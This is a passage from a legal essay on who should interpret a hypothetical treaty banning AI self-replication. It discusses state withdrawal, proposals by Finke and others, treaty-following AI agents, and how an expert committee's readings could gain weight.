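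A state that has already joined can leave. When North Korea withdrew from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003, it cited an IAEA resolution and what it saw as hostile American policy, but a government that wanted nuclear weapons would probably have found another reason to leave. Trinidad's departure from the Optional Protocol is a clearer example of a state leaving because of how a committee read its obligations.

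A state's withdrawal is a greater risk for an AI treaty because so few countries host leading developers. A human rights treaty with 174 parties can continue without one of them, but a ban on AI self-replication loses most of its purpose if the state that leaves is the one where the system was built.

One way to keep states from leaving a treaty is to impose heavy penalties for withdrawal, as Scher and colleagues propose. But a state that would have to surrender its chips if it left will be more hesitant to join. The other way is to keep the experts' powers modest enough that the important states stay. Which is better depends on whether those states believe AI is dangerous. Finke explicitly makes the same assumption, expecting governments that are more worried about AI to care less about sovereignty, as they did when they accepted nuclear inspections.

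### Recent proposals on who should interpret an AI treaty

Work since 2025 has focused on limits and verification more than on who decides what the limits mean. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews some writers who think new treaties are infeasible for now and prefer to coordinate existing institutions. A Völkerrechtsblog post on China's July 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation argues that the problem is fundamentally institutional. Creating an institution would still leave open whether its reading prevails over a member's.

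Finke recommends that an AI agreement set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the agreement's limits, but that the parties have to agree to them, because an organisation acting alone might set conditions that are too lax or too strict. If the parties cannot agree within five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. These rules protect state consent, but one government could block agreement, so Finke suggests that the drafters might instead name a smaller group of states whose agreement is enough.

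His proposal concerns when to loosen a limit, and it would work well for setting the threshold in the hypothetical case. The committee would recommend 50%, with reasons, and the parties would adopt it, change it or leave it open. The proposal doesn't suit the measurement, because having governments vote on whether a system copied itself 12 times would add nothing.

*Treaty-Following AI* considers having AI systems interpret the treaty themselves. States would build their AI agents to refuse instructions that violate it. The article notes that the Vienna Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so it does not exclude machines. An agent's reading would guide its own behaviour but would not bind anyone else. To make the agents predictable, the parties could test them until everyone found their readings acceptable, or could write special rules of interpretation and set up an arbitral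 body.

This would not settle the disagreement over "capable". The article warns that agents working for different parties could pursue opposite interpretations. The objector's agents would presumably apply the objector's reading of "capable", and the supporters' agents would apply the committee's, unless the treaty named a single source they all had to follow. States would then have to decide in advance whether that source was the committee, the question they avoid when they write that experts may issue "comments".

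### What makes a reading weigh more

If the treaty does not make the committee's reading binding, the committee has to earn any weight that reading carries. Courts and governments have considered several features when deciding how much weight to give, and a new AI body could control most of them.

- Reasons tied to the text. The Nordic governments would judge a reading by its quality, which is mostly a matter of its reasons. The AI committee should explain why a model without its safeguards is the "system" the treaty refers to, and it should answer the objector's argument in the ruling itself. A bare announcement that 50% is the line would deserve little weight, however distinguished the members.
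- Consultation with the parties. If the committee had circulated a draft and asked for comments, it might have learned of the safeguards argument before voting. Consultation also makes silence slightly more meaningful, because a government that ignored a direct request for its opinion is harder to describe as a bystander. It still does not count as agreement.
- Near-unanimity. Fourteen votes to four is a clear majority but hardly a consensus, and a court would want to know what the four disagreed with. Support among the parties matters as well. Thirty of 60 is modest, and it would count for more if the supporters included states that host developers and would have to apply the reading to their own companies.
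- Consistency over time. This helped the ILO bodies before the International Court of Justice, but a new committee has no record. It will also need to change its tests as AI develops, and an objector will call each change an inconsistency. The committee can reduce this problem by keeping its account of what "capable" means fixed and putting the number of runs and the test conditions in a separate document that it updates on a published schedule.

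The objecting state's conduct should count too. The state that hosts the company has the strongest motive to resist the ruling and the best access to the facts, so outsiders can learn very little from its objection alone, but more from its reasons. If it offers to let the committee test the commercial version with the safeguards on, the committee should take the objection seriously. If it refuses access and repeats that the ruling isn't binding, other parties have good grounds to prefer the committee's account of the facts.

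The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for red lines that are "clear and verifiable", and the hypothetical treaty is neither, because its drafters left the hardest word undefined. The committee could still strengthen its position by voting separately on each part of the ruling. Members might vote 18 to 0 that the system copied itself 12 times, 15 to 3 that the treaty covers a system whose safeguards a user can remove, and only 10 to 8 for the 50% threshold. A court, or a government that had stayed silent, could then rely on the first two findings without accepting the third, and the objecting state would have to say which findings it disputes.
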